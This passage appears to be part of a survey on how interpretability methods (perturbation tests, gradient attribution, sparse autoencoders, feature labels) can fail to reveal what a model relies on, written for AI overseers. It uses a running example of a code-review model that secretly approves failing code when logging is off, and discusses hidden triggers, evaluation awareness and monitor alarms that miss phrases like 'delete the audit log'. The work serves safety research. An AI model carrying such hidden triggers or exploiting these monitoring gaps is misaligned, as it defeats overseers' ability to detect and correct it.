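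Another remedy is to remove whole objects instead of pixels. The FunnyBirds benchmark uses artificial birds whose beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail can each be removed cleanly. *ConEx* (2026) uses 500 of these images to score separately whether an explanation covers all the important parts and whether it covers only important parts. These scores are close to the recall and precision an overseer would want, but they are available only because the images were built from known parts.

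Attention masking blocks a transformer from using parts of its input without changing the input itself. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compared this technique with ordinary replacement. The researchers trained a classifier to sort breast MRI scans into malignant, benign and no lesion, then ran deletion tests on 116 scans. They either replaced image patches with black, white or the darkest value in the scan, or excluded the patches through attention masking. The black and white values lay outside the range found in any test scan.

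The table gives the area under the deletion curve for a random ranking and three of the heat-map methods. Lower is better.

| Method | Black | White | Darkest value in scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

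With black patches, the test barely distinguishes a heat map from a random ranking, and HiResCAM does slightly worse than random. With attention masking, all three methods do clearly better than random. Poolpol and colleagues attribute the poor results for black and white patches to the unnatural images and consider attention masking the more reliable test.

They also conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on how patches are removed, but their deletion results support a weaker claim. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout are the top two in every column, and although their order changes, their confidence intervals overlap. The gap between a good method and no method changes far more than the ranking does. Rankings do differ between deletion and insertion, with HiResCAM moving up to third among the methods tested on insertion.

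The study covers only one task and one model, so its results may not carry over to other models. The model was right only 57% of the time, but this isn't a serious problem because an explanation can be faithful to a bad model. Attention masking also doesn't solve the OR problem. It shows more clearly what happens when part of a scan is missing, but it gives no information about a feature that none of the 116 scans contained.

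### Why different tests prefer different explanations

Researchers could average the results of these tests, despite their individual flaws, if the tests all measured the same property. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) checked whether they do, with methods psychologists use to assess personality and ability tests. They ranked the heat-map methods on each image and measured how consistent the rankings were using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if the order is the same on every image and 0 if it is random.

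The study used a classifier of small colour images, four heat-map methods and an edge detector that ignores the model. It scored the heat maps by removing the most relevant pixels first, by removing the least relevant first, and by correlating each pixel's score with the effect of changing that pixel alone. To remove or change a pixel, it replaced the pixel with either the average colour or a random one.

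The scores varied widely between images and changed with details such as the replacement colour. The different tests did not appear to measure the same kind of faithfulness. The scores were also unreliable for individual heat maps. This is a particular concern for an overseer investigating an incident, who has one output to explain and little use for a method's average over 10,000 images.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* shows that tests can disagree even without measurement error. Its example is a model with four features, all present in the input, and an output of 20. Removing feature 1 alone lowers the output by 12, and removing feature 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers it by 3, 2 or 1, respectively. The paper compares three explanations of this model, taking the two highest-scoring features of each as its rationale.

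| Scores for features 1 to 4 | Rationale | Infidelity (low is best) | Sufficiency gap (low is best) | Comprehensiveness (high is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does best on one test. The scores 12, 3, 2, 1 exactly match the effects of removing single features, so their infidelity is 0 when the test removes one feature at a time. But the rationale made up of features 1 and 2 has the worst sufficiency gap, because those two features alone produce an output of only 1. Feature 1 adds 12 to the output when the other three features are present, but at most 1 when only feature 2 is present, and a single score per feature cannot represent this difference.

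In the OR model, which explanation has the lower infidelity depends on which removals a researcher includes. At T = 1, L = 1, if the test removes only one feature at a time, scores of 0 and 0 have an infidelity of 0, the best possible score, while the Shapley values of 1/2 and 1/2 have an infidelity of 1/4. A researcher who uses only this test will prefer the explanation in which neither feature matters. If the test also removes both features together and gives all three removals equal weight, the Shapley values have the lower infidelity, 1/6 against 1/3.

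The paper concludes that the tests check different claims, so the choice between them should depend on what the explanation is for. This accounts well for reversals like those in the table, but not for the instability that Tomsett and colleagues found, where the results of a single test changed with the replacement colour. An overseer worried about omissions has reason to run both the sufficiency and the comprehensiveness test, and to remove features in combination. However, the number of combinations doubles with each added feature and exceeds a million for twenty features.

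### Testing explanations on real cases only

*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) describes AXE ("agnostic explanation evaluation"), a test that avoids artificial inputs. (A Rashomon set is a group of models that perform about equally well but may reach their answers differently.) AXE takes the few features that an explanation ranks highest and finds the real cases in a dataset that are most similar on those features alone. It then predicts the model's output for the original case from the model's outputs for these neighbours. It repeats this for every case, using that case's own explanation, and reports the share of correct predictions.

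Suppose a model turns down a loan and the explanation ranks income highest. AXE looks up applicants with similar incomes. If the model turned most of them down too, the explanation passes for this case. If it approved most of them, income alone doesn't predict the decision.

People can build models that mislead explanation methods. Rawal and colleagues used ten such models, trained on lending and criminal justice data. Each model based its decisions on race or gender while appearing to use a harmless feature. For every model, they compared explanations that correctly ranked race or gender first with explanations that ranked a harmless feature first. A good test should give the correct explanations a higher score.

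AXE scored the correct explanation above the decoy for all ten models, with correct explanations between 0.955 and 1 and decoys between 0.68 and 0.77. The researchers also tried two perturbation tests. The first, much like comprehensiveness, measures how much the output changes when the top features change. It failed for three of the ten models, including a lending model where it gave the decoy 0.148 and the correct explanation 0.032. The second, much like sufficiency, measures how little the output changes when the unimportant features change. It failed for seven models.

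This is a good result in an easy setting. The models made yes-or-no decisions from tables of data, a single feature determined each decision, and the researchers wrote the competing explanations themselves. Language models have far more features, and it is much less clear which of their inputs should count as neighbours.

AXE also lacks the main advantage of perturbation tests, which is that they intervene. It measures whether a feature predicts the output, so a feature the model ignores can score just as well as the real cause if the two always occur together. If one team always switched logging off and no other team did, AXE could not distinguish the team's name from the logging setting.

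Using real cases doesn't help with rare ones either. Suppose every explanation of the code reviewer ranks the test result first. For failing code with logging off, AXE would look up other cases of failing code, nearly all of which the model rejected, and wrongly predict a rejection. An overseer who checked that case would see that the explanation had failed, but such cases are so rare that the overall score would still be almost perfect.

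## Why feature attribution can miss the deciding feature

Researchers use perturbation tests to evaluate attribution scores that have already been computed. Many of the heat maps they test this way come from the model's gradients, and the calculation that turns gradients into scores can give the deciding feature a score near zero.

### How gradients become scores

The gradient of an output S with respect to an input feature xⱼ, written ∂S/∂xⱼ, is the rate at which S changes when xⱼ changes slightly and everything else stays fixed. Training software already computes gradients to adjust a network's weights, so it can also compute the gradient for every pixel of an image in one backward pass through the network. A gradient saliency map displays these numbers as a picture.

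Suppose a model scores knee X-rays for arthritis using two features that range from 0 to 1. One is t, how clearly a hospital's tag shows in the corner of the image, and the other is n, how far the joint has narrowed, which is a real sign of the disease. The score is

S = σ(20t − 10) + 0.1n, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. For an X-ray with t = 1 and n = 1, S is about 1.1. Removing the tag would lower S by almost 1, while removing the narrowing would lower it by only 0.1, so the tag decides the result. But the gradient is 0.0009 for the tag and 0.1 for the narrowing. The tag's gradient is so small because the curve has saturated, so making an already clear tag slightly fainter has almost no effect.

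Integrated gradients deals with saturation by averaging the gradient over a path. It starts at a baseline input x̄, which stands for the absence of the features, and moves in a straight line to the actual input x:

score of feature j = (xⱼ − x̄ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂xⱼ (x̄ + α(x − x̄)) dα

In practice, the software averages the gradient at a few dozen points along the line. Like Shapley values, the resulting scores have the sum-to-output property. For the X-ray model, these scores depend heavily on the baseline.

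| Method | Tag | Narrowing |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the X-ray itself | 0.0009 | 0.1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline with no tag and no narrowing (t = 0, n = 0) | 0.9999 | 0.1 |
| Integrated gradients, average image from a hospital that tags most X-rays (t = 0.9, n = 0.5) | 0.0003 | 0.05 |
| Integrated gradients, same knee without the narrowing (t = 1, n = 0) | 0 | 0.1 |

Only one of the three baselines exposes the tag. The factor (xⱼ − x̄ⱼ) gives a score of exactly zero to any feature that has the same value in the input and the baseline, however the model uses that feature. For example, an all-black baseline gives a score of zero to every black mark in an image.

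Researchers keep trying to fix this problem. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) lists versions of integrated gradients that blur the input progressively, average over many baselines or take a different path. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) recommends medically meaningful baselines. It proves a limit on how far the scores can differ from those a true counterfactual of the patient's data would give, and the limit tightens as the baseline gets closer to that counterfactual. But if a doctor imagines the counterfactual as the same knee in good health, the tag stays in the image and scores zero, as in the last row of the table.

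Plain gradients sometimes reveal a feature's influence when integrated gradients does not. The smooth function T + L − TL represents the code reviewer's rule, T OR L. For an ordinary rejection, where the tests fail and logging is on (T = 0 and L = 0), the gradient for L is 1, which reveals the logging exception. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros gives L a score of 0 because the input and the baseline are identical. For an ordinary approval, both methods give L a score of 0, as do Shapley values.

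### Do the maps depend on the model?

A heat map that traces an object's outline can look like an explanation even if it has little to do with the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed that an edge detector, which uses no model, produces pictures much like those of some attribution methods. They therefore tested whether the maps change when the model does.

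In one check, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, until the whole network was random. In the other, they trained a new network on the training images with their labels shuffled. It memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images. In both checks, they compared the altered network's maps with the original's for the same images.

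Randomising the weights barely changed the maps from guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, however much of the network was random. Guided backpropagation sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, and Guided GradCAM combines it with GradCAM. Plain gradient maps and GradCAM maps did change. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. In one example, a bird's outline was still recognisable after several blocks of layers had become random, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their scores stayed similar. But the signs of the scores, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the answer, were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were random.

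The outline remains because these scores multiply the gradient by the input, or by the input's difference from the baseline. With a black baseline, the black background of a handwritten digit always scores zero, so the map shows a digit whatever the weights are. A person could easily mistake such a map for a sensible explanation, even if the network had learned nothing. A map that doesn't change at all when the weights change can't show whether a network relies on a hospital tag.

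Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the choice of tasks had confounded the weight-randomisation result. In a digit-recognition task, the digit is the only thing in the image, so a correct map of a trained network should highlight it. A random network may represent the image well enough for its map to highlight the digit too. The two maps would then match because of the image, so the match would not be evidence against the method.

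They built tasks in which the correct map would differ from an untrained network's. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify what had been added, if anything. In another, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. In the examples they show, guided backpropagation highlighted the object that mattered and its maps clearly differed from the untrained network's, so by this standard it passes the check.

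The reply covers only two methods and relies on judging example maps by eye, but its logic is sound. An unchanged map doesn't prove that a method ignores the model. Still, on ordinary images, a user of guided backpropagation can't tell from the map whether the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld also point out that if both guided backpropagation and plain gradients pass, the check may be too weak to help choose between methods. A method that passes can also produce a map that leaves out the tag, because the check only tests whether the map depends on the model.

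### What the impossibility theorem says

SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, and integrated gradients owe much of their reputation to properties their designers could prove. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that two of these properties, sum-to-output and linearity, together make the scores unreliable for a question people often use them to answer. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

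The user wants to know how the output would change if one feature moved by up to some distance δ from its present value while the other features stayed the same. For example, does the output depend on the tag at all? The user must choose between two possible answers, such as "flat" and "changing", from the scores alone. Specificity is the chance of answering "flat" when the model is flat, and sensitivity is the chance of answering "changing" when it is changing. Each is measured on whichever model the user does worst on. The theorem states that for any method with both properties, and any rule for reading its scores,

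specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Someone who ignores the scores and tosses a coin gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The methods do no better than random guessing in the sense that no way of reading the scores has a better worst-case guarantee than the coin toss. The theorem doesn't imply that the scores mislead people half the time on every model.

The result requires that the baseline lie at least partly outside the range within δ of the feature's value, and that the possible models include piecewise linear functions, which ordinary neural networks can represent.

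The idea behind the proof is easiest to see with one feature, whose value is 1 in the input and 0 in the baseline. The sum-to-output property forces the feature's score to equal the model's output at 1 minus its output at 0. Suppose model A stays flat at 0.5 as the feature goes from 0.8 to 1.2, while model B rises steadily from 0.3 to 0.7. Both models output 0.5 at the input. Their outputs outside that range can take any values, so suppose both also output 0.5 at the baseline. The score is then 0 for both models, although only A is flat near the input. Any rule the user applies to this score answers "changing" with the same probability r for both models. Specificity is therefore at most 1 − r and sensitivity at most r, so their sum is at most 1. The same argument works for any other score, because the baseline outputs can be chosen to give both models that score. Linearity extends it to models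 with many features.

The theorem limits what a user can infer from the scores of SHAP and integrated gradients, which meet both of its requirements. Sarpong and Commey describe a different result when they summarise it as showing that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at the same time. Their summary is closer to *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), which shows that if two correlated features have equal effects and symmetric causal roles, any model that ranks one above the other has an equally accurate counterpart with the ranking reversed. An explanation of one training run may therefore not hold for the next.

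Worst cases may never occur in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, changed single features by up to 10% of their range, and checked whether the scores predicted the effects. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and two other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The image test was harsh because it treated each pixel as a feature, and a single pixel seldom matters much.

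Extra assumptions can get around the theorem. If the model is linear, all these methods recover its behaviour exactly. If the user cares only about sufficiently small changes, the plain gradient answers the question perfectly, although the saturated X-ray model shows how little a very small change can reveal. Otherwise, the user can skip the scores and query the model directly. If the output can change at most L times as fast as the feature, then n random queries within a distance δ will detect a dependence of size ε with no false alarms and

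sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries detect the dependence 92% of the time. But the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% requires roughly 20,000 queries. The user also has to know which pixels to vary.

### Finding a cue that nobody suspects

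An overseer checking a model for unexpected influences doesn't know which pixels to vary, and may hope that a heat map will show them. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran the closest test of this hope in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. Using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, they added a spurious cue to all the training images of one class. A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task, and theirs was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as defective if adding the cue to other images switched its answer to that class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if every cue did so less than 10% of the time.

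They then compared heat maps using a visual similarity score. A score of 1 means identical, 0.5 to 0.7 means moderately similar, and 0.2 to 0.4 means weakly similar. The results below are for the tag on hand X-rays.

| Comparison | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Defective model, tagged image, against an ideal map of the tag alone | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Defective model against normal model, untagged images | 0.35 | 0.75 |
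| Normal model, tagged image, against an ideal map of the tag alone | 0.46 | 0.61 |

If an investigator already suspects the tag and chooses a tagged image, the map highlights the tag. But the maps also highlight it to some extent for the normal model, which doesn't use it, so they can cause false alarms. All the methods performed poorly on the blurred background. A heat map shows where in the image the model is sensitive, so it can highlight the background without showing that the blur is what matters.

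The researchers conclude from the untagged images that the maps don't alert a user to an unknown tag. Their figure of 0.35 gives this only limited support, because it means the two models' maps did look different. But an overseer rarely has a normal copy of the same model to compare with, and a map of an untagged image can't highlight the tag.

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). People who saw only the defective model's predictions gave it a median rating of 4. Those who also saw maps from SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image, gave it a median of 3, with or without a warning about spurious cues. The maps had some effect, since people who saw SmoothGrad maps for a normal model without the warning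 gave it a 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and none of the explanations led people without the warning to reject the defective model. The only median below 3 was a 2, from people who had the warning and used TCAV, a method that measures how much a model's output depends on concepts the user defines in advance.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may still be effective for detecting unknown cues, and compares explanations from models that rely on a cue with explanations from models that don't. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) needs only one model, because it compares each explanation with those of a reference population of inputs. It tested classifiers that take both an image and a text. Planting a marker in the images raised the image's average share of the attribution from 39.6% to 74.9%, and planting a line of text naming a site raised the text's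 share from 41.2% to 72.9%. On one of the two datasets, a randomly chosen shortcut case looked more unusual than a randomly chosen normal case 98.7% of the time, and on the other it always did.

This is progress because nobody has to guess the cue. But it works only if some of the inputs contain the cue and most of the reference population doesn't. For example, if nearly every X-ray carries the tag, relying on the tag looks normal.

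### Attribution on current language models

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so researchers can compute gradient scores for words as well as pixels. Choosing a baseline is harder for words because it isn't clear what should stand in for an absent word. Many researchers use an embedding of zeros, which the model never encountered in training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that a valid baseline has to be something the model has seen, which a developer can arrange by training the model on texts with masked words. This doesn't help with most models already in use.

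In an example from *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros gave most of the credit to the earliest tokens and obscured "Columbia", the word whose meaning was decisive. Transformers tend to direct a lot of attention to the first few tokens regardless of their content, and the paper concludes that integrated gradients performs poorly for large language models.

Safety researchers still use the method in this form. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) applied it to two small Phi-3 models, with a baseline of zeros and 50 steps along the path, to find the words in a prompt that lead the models to classify it as a test rather than real use. The resulting list gives an overseer specific words to change, but the decisive word could be missing from it, as "Columbia" nearly was. The paper also dropped tokens that appeared fewer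 than three times, so the list omits any cue rarer than that.

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, tested attribution on real mistakes by language models with fewer than 8 billion parameters. They found the first wrong token in each failed answer and scored each prompt token by how much it favoured the wrong token over a correct alternative. This required that a single token would have put the answer back on track and that the model clearly preferred the wrong one. Only about a fifth of the 926 failures met these conditions, and only 17% did on tasks in which the model acted as an agent. Even then, the scores were informative only some of the time. The conditions were deliberately strict, but many of the failures that an overseer investigates, such as a plan that goes wrong gradually, have no single wrong token.

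Newer methods do better. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) also traces influence through the text that the model writes before its answer. It beat ordinary attribution in all 40 comparisons on two question sets, by 11% on average. However, these comparisons used perturbation tests, so they can miss the same alternative causes. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) instead used a planted cue, adding actors' names to film reviews so that the name predicted the verdict. A method that follows the attention components responsible for the shortcut separated these names from other words better than existing attribution methods.

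Researchers also use attribution to rank internal features. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared scores for 116 features from a sparse autoencoder with the effects of changing each feature directly. The scores correlated only weakly with the size of the effect (0.26 to 0.28) and did not reliably predict its direction. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with a hidden trigger that makes them answer in French. It warns that a feature in a late layer can score highly because it helps produce the French text, even if changing that feature does not control the trigger.

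Attribution still takes little compute and can suggest which features to examine. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) found that gradient scores were the only internal method that reliably helped investigators in a test with planted rules. An overseer can check a high-scoring feature by ablating it, but a low score doesn't show that a feature had no influence.

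## Internal features that dictionaries and circuits leave out

An attribution method can only score the features it receives. The list of internal features usually comes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), so a feature missing from the SAE's dictionary never gets a score. Circuits often have the same gaps because researchers use dictionary entries as nodes.

### Why dictionaries favour common features

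Let ĥ be an SAE's reconstruction of the activations h, built from dictionary entries with strengths α₁, α₂ and so on. Training adjusts the SAE to minimise

loss = average over tokens of [ |h − ĥ|² + λ(α₁ + α₂ + …) ]

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The other term, weighted by λ, is a penalty on the strengths, which are never negative. The penalty pushes most strengths to zero, so few entries are active. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the strongest entries.

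Take a feature that is present on a fraction p of tokens, where it adds a vector of length a to the activations, and assume that it doesn't overlap with any other feature. Without an entry for it, the squared error on those tokens is a². With an entry of length 1 pointing in the right direction, the best strength is a − λ/2, and the average loss falls by

saving = p(a − λ/2)²

Suppose λ is 0.2. A feature of length 1 present on 1% of tokens saves 0.0081. A feature five times as strong but present on only one token in a million saves 0.000024, less than 1/300 as much. The dictionary has limited room, so the common feature gets the entry. A feature shorter than λ/2 gets no entry, however common it is. The formula also shows why the penalty makes an SAE underestimate feature strengths, a bias that *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes.

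Including a feature in a dictionary reduces the training loss by an amount that depends on how often the feature occurs and how large it is, but not on what the model does with it. A feature that makes a model insert a vulnerability into code reduces the loss no more than an equally common and equally large feature for semicolons.

If every feature is simply present or absent, the best dictionary of N entries covers the N most common features, and a larger one adds less common features, according to Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. Real dictionaries seem to follow roughly this order. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) report in *Resurrecting the Salmon* that Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, could list all the boroughs of London, but a dictionary of 34 million entries had features for only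 about 60% of them.

Enlarging a dictionary may help less if some features vary continuously, like a direction on a compass. An SAE can keep lowering its loss by covering a common feature like this with more and more entries, each for a narrower range of directions. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, a single such feature took up most of a dictionary of 100 million entries, which covered only 3 million features. Michaud and colleagues don't know whether this happens in real models. When their artificial features varied in strength as well as direction, which may be more realistic, the SAEs soon stopped adding entries for them.

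### High reconstruction scores with features missing

Researchers usually judge an SAE by its variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Suppose a feature is active on one token in a million and carries 10% of the variance there, and the total variance on that token is typical. Leaving the feature out lowers variance explained by

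0.000001 × 0.1 = 0.0000001

or one ten-millionth. A score of 0.85 would become 0.8499999. No one would notice the difference, although the feature might decide what the model does on the tokens where it appears.

Even if an SAE learns a feature this rare, a researcher may discard the entry. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) classed entries active on fewer than one token in a million as dead and left them out of its test of how well labels fit. This is reasonable for measuring a dictionary's average quality, but it also excludes any working entry for a very rare trigger.

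Their main experiment used artificial activations, so they knew the true features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them. They then trained four SAE designs with exactly 3,200 entries and a target of 20 active entries at a time. These settings are ideal, and nobody could choose them for a real model. They counted a feature as recovered if some entry had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it (1 means the same direction).

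When all the features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance, but one of these, BatchTopK, recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them, so the task was possible. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK succeeded because it sets a hard limit on the number of active entries for each input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

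They also tried a heavy-tailed setting, in which some features appeared on about 6% of inputs and others on only 3 in a million. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. These artificial features occurred independently of one another, unlike those in a language model, so the percentages may not carry over. But the experiment shows that a design can score fairly well on reconstruction and still miss most of the features, especially the rare ones.

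The true features in real activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions that had little chance to learn. In one version, every entry had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. This version explained 79% of the variance, against 85% for the fully trained SAE of the same design. In another design, the constrained version's labels predicted when entries would be active with 88% accuracy, against 90% for the fully trained SAE. The constrained version also did as well or better on a test of causal editing, which swaps entries to change one fact (the country Paris is in) without changing others (the language its people speak).

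However, a similarity of 0.8 lets an entry turn by up to 37 degrees, so these dictionaries were not fully random. When the researchers fixed the entries completely, variance explained fell to 58% and the causal editing score fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6. The tests can therefore distinguish a trained dictionary from a random one, but not from one whose entries stayed close to their random starting points. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a judgment of SAEs themselves.

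A single dominant direction can inflate the reconstruction score further. In many transformers, a few of the numbers in an activation are enormous at certain tokens, often the first one, almost regardless of what the text is about. As Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, explain, these massive activations can put up to 99.9% of the variance along one direction, which an SAE reconstructs almost perfectly. If w is that direction's share of the variance, then

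unexplained overall = w × (unexplained along that direction) + (1 − w) × (unexplained elsewhere)

In the open model Qwen-2.5-7B, the share of variance along the dominant direction, w, is about 0.9989. Delisle and Tan's SAEs explained almost all the variance along that direction but left 33% unexplained elsewhere. Because the other directions hold only 0.0011 of the total variance, the unexplained share overall was 0.0011 × 0.33, or about 0.0004, and the dictionary explained 99.96% of the variance.

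Massive activations also make ablation less reliable. Many different combinations of entries can rebuild the dominant direction, as long as their other parts cancel out. Ablating one entry breaks the cancellation and disrupts the model, so the entry looks important. Delisle and Tan retrained a GPT-2 SAE from a different random start. Of the 50 entries with the largest ablation effects in the original SAE, 47 had no counterpart in the new one, compared with about 27 of 50 entries chosen at random. An overseer who sees a large ablation effect may therefore have found an artifact of the dictionary's training.

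Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards fixed much of this. Between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 entries then recurred, up from 4–39.5%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the unexplained share outside the dominant direction fell by about a third, to roughly 22%. These were small dictionaries trained on 5 million tokens, and larger ones should do better. Several published dictionaries barely have the problem, because their developers rescaled the activations first. In Gemma Scope 2, a newer collection from Google, the unexplained share is typically about twice as large outside the dominant direction as overall.

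### What the unexplained remainder contains

The difference h − ĥ might be noise, or it might contain features that the SAE has not learned. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used a linear formula to predict much of this difference from the original activations. This is what we would expect if features are directions in the activations and the SAE's dictionary is missing many of them.

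An SAE's error can be linearly predictable even when no features are missing. An SAE that had every feature but underestimated each one's strength by 10% would leave an error of 0.1h (setting aside the average activation), which a linear formula could predict perfectly. The part of the error that a linear formula can't predict is harder to interpret, since it may come from features that aren't simple directions or from errors the SAE itself introduces.

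O'Neill and colleagues tested whether a narrower dictionary would leave less unexplained. They trained SAEs on about 195,000 medical questions and answers and compared them with general SAEs for the same Gemma models. The medical SAEs explained about 15–20% more of the variance and left a smaller linearly predictable error. They also had entries for specific clinical concepts, such as infectious mononucleosis. This supports the view that part of what general dictionaries leave unexplained consists of features too rare for them to include.

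An overseer concerned about a model's behaviour in code review can train an SAE on code reviews, which should cover more of the relevant features than an SAE trained on web pages. But the overseer still has to choose the domain, and within that domain the SAE will again capture common features better than rare ones. For example, if logging is off in 0.1% of code reviews, a feature representing that condition will still be rare.

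Changing the number of active entries can make a dictionary worse while its score improves. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, built artificial activations from 50 known features, of which 11 were present on average, and allowed an SAE only 5 active entries. The SAE learned entries that mixed features that often occurred together, because a mixed entry recovers a little of several features. Its reconstruction error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary with exactly the right entries under the same limit, so a researcher choosing between them by this score would have rejected the correct dictionary.

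Features that tend not to occur together also mix, with the opposite sign. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's example, an entry for French poetry could contain a negative component of the Harry Potter feature. They argue that most SAEs in common use allow too few active entries. If they are right, some safety-relevant features that seem to be missing may have no entry of their own but be spread in parts across entries with unrelated labels.

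### Exceptions in entries and omissions in labels

An overseer may find an entry for the right concept and still be unable to rely on it. In feature absorption, an entry seems to track a general concept but fails to activate in some cases because a more specific entry activates instead. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for checking dictionary labels, reports an entry in Gemma-2-9B that was active on words starting with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own entry.

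The SAE objective favors keeping a general entry inactive whenever a more specific one is active, because this lowers the loss. Suppose "state" adds two perpendicular vectors of length 1 to the activations, one for starting with "sta" and one for the word itself. If two separate entries represent them, each has a strength of 1 and the penalty is 2λ. If the entry for "state" combines both directions and the "sta" entry stays inactive, the reconstruction is just as good, but the single entry needs a strength of √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ.

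*A is for Absorption* (2024) measured this on Google's Gemma Scope dictionaries, using entries for the first letter of a word, where the right answer is obvious. Absorption was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active entries. A larger dictionary may therefore not solve the problem of rare features, since the additional specific entries can create new exceptions in the general ones.

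An exception to "starts with sta" is harmless, but a similar exception could matter if an overseer sets an alarm on an entry for text about destroying records. If the phrase "delete the audit log" is frequent enough to have its own entry, the alarm may not go off for that phrase, even though it was meant to. Looking at the examples on which the general entry is active won't reveal this, because they all fit its label. Kim and colleagues' experts noticed the missing "state" only when they compared the two entries.

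Labels can also leave things out. A language model usually writes them after reading some of the texts on which an entry is active, and it may describe the general topic of those texts but miss a narrower pattern they share. In the code reviewer, which approves failing code when logging is off, an entry might be active only on lines that turn logging off. The label "configuration settings" would be true of all those lines, but it would omit that they turn logging off, which an overseer needs to know.

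The usual test of a label would miss this. Korznikov and colleagues, for example, gave a second model an entry's label and 100 texts, 50 on which the entry was active and 50 random ones on which it wasn't, and asked which were which. If only one of the random texts contains a configuration setting, a model using the label "configuration settings" would sort 99 of the 100 correctly. Comparing the entry's texts with near misses, such as configuration files that leave logging on, would be a much harder test.

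Kim and colleagues tried to estimate how often labels have such gaps. Three experts each used DECODE to sort the 16,384 entries of one dictionary for Gemma-2-9B. Two categories were for labels that omit something the active texts share. "Missed Syntax" covers patterns in the wording, such as a common prefix, and "Missed Context" covers a common topic, domain or tone.

| Expert | Missed Syntax | Missed Context | Share of all entries |
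|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 70 | 731 | 4.9% |
| P2 | 1,187 | 243 | 8.7% |
| P3 | 820 | 590 | 8.6% |

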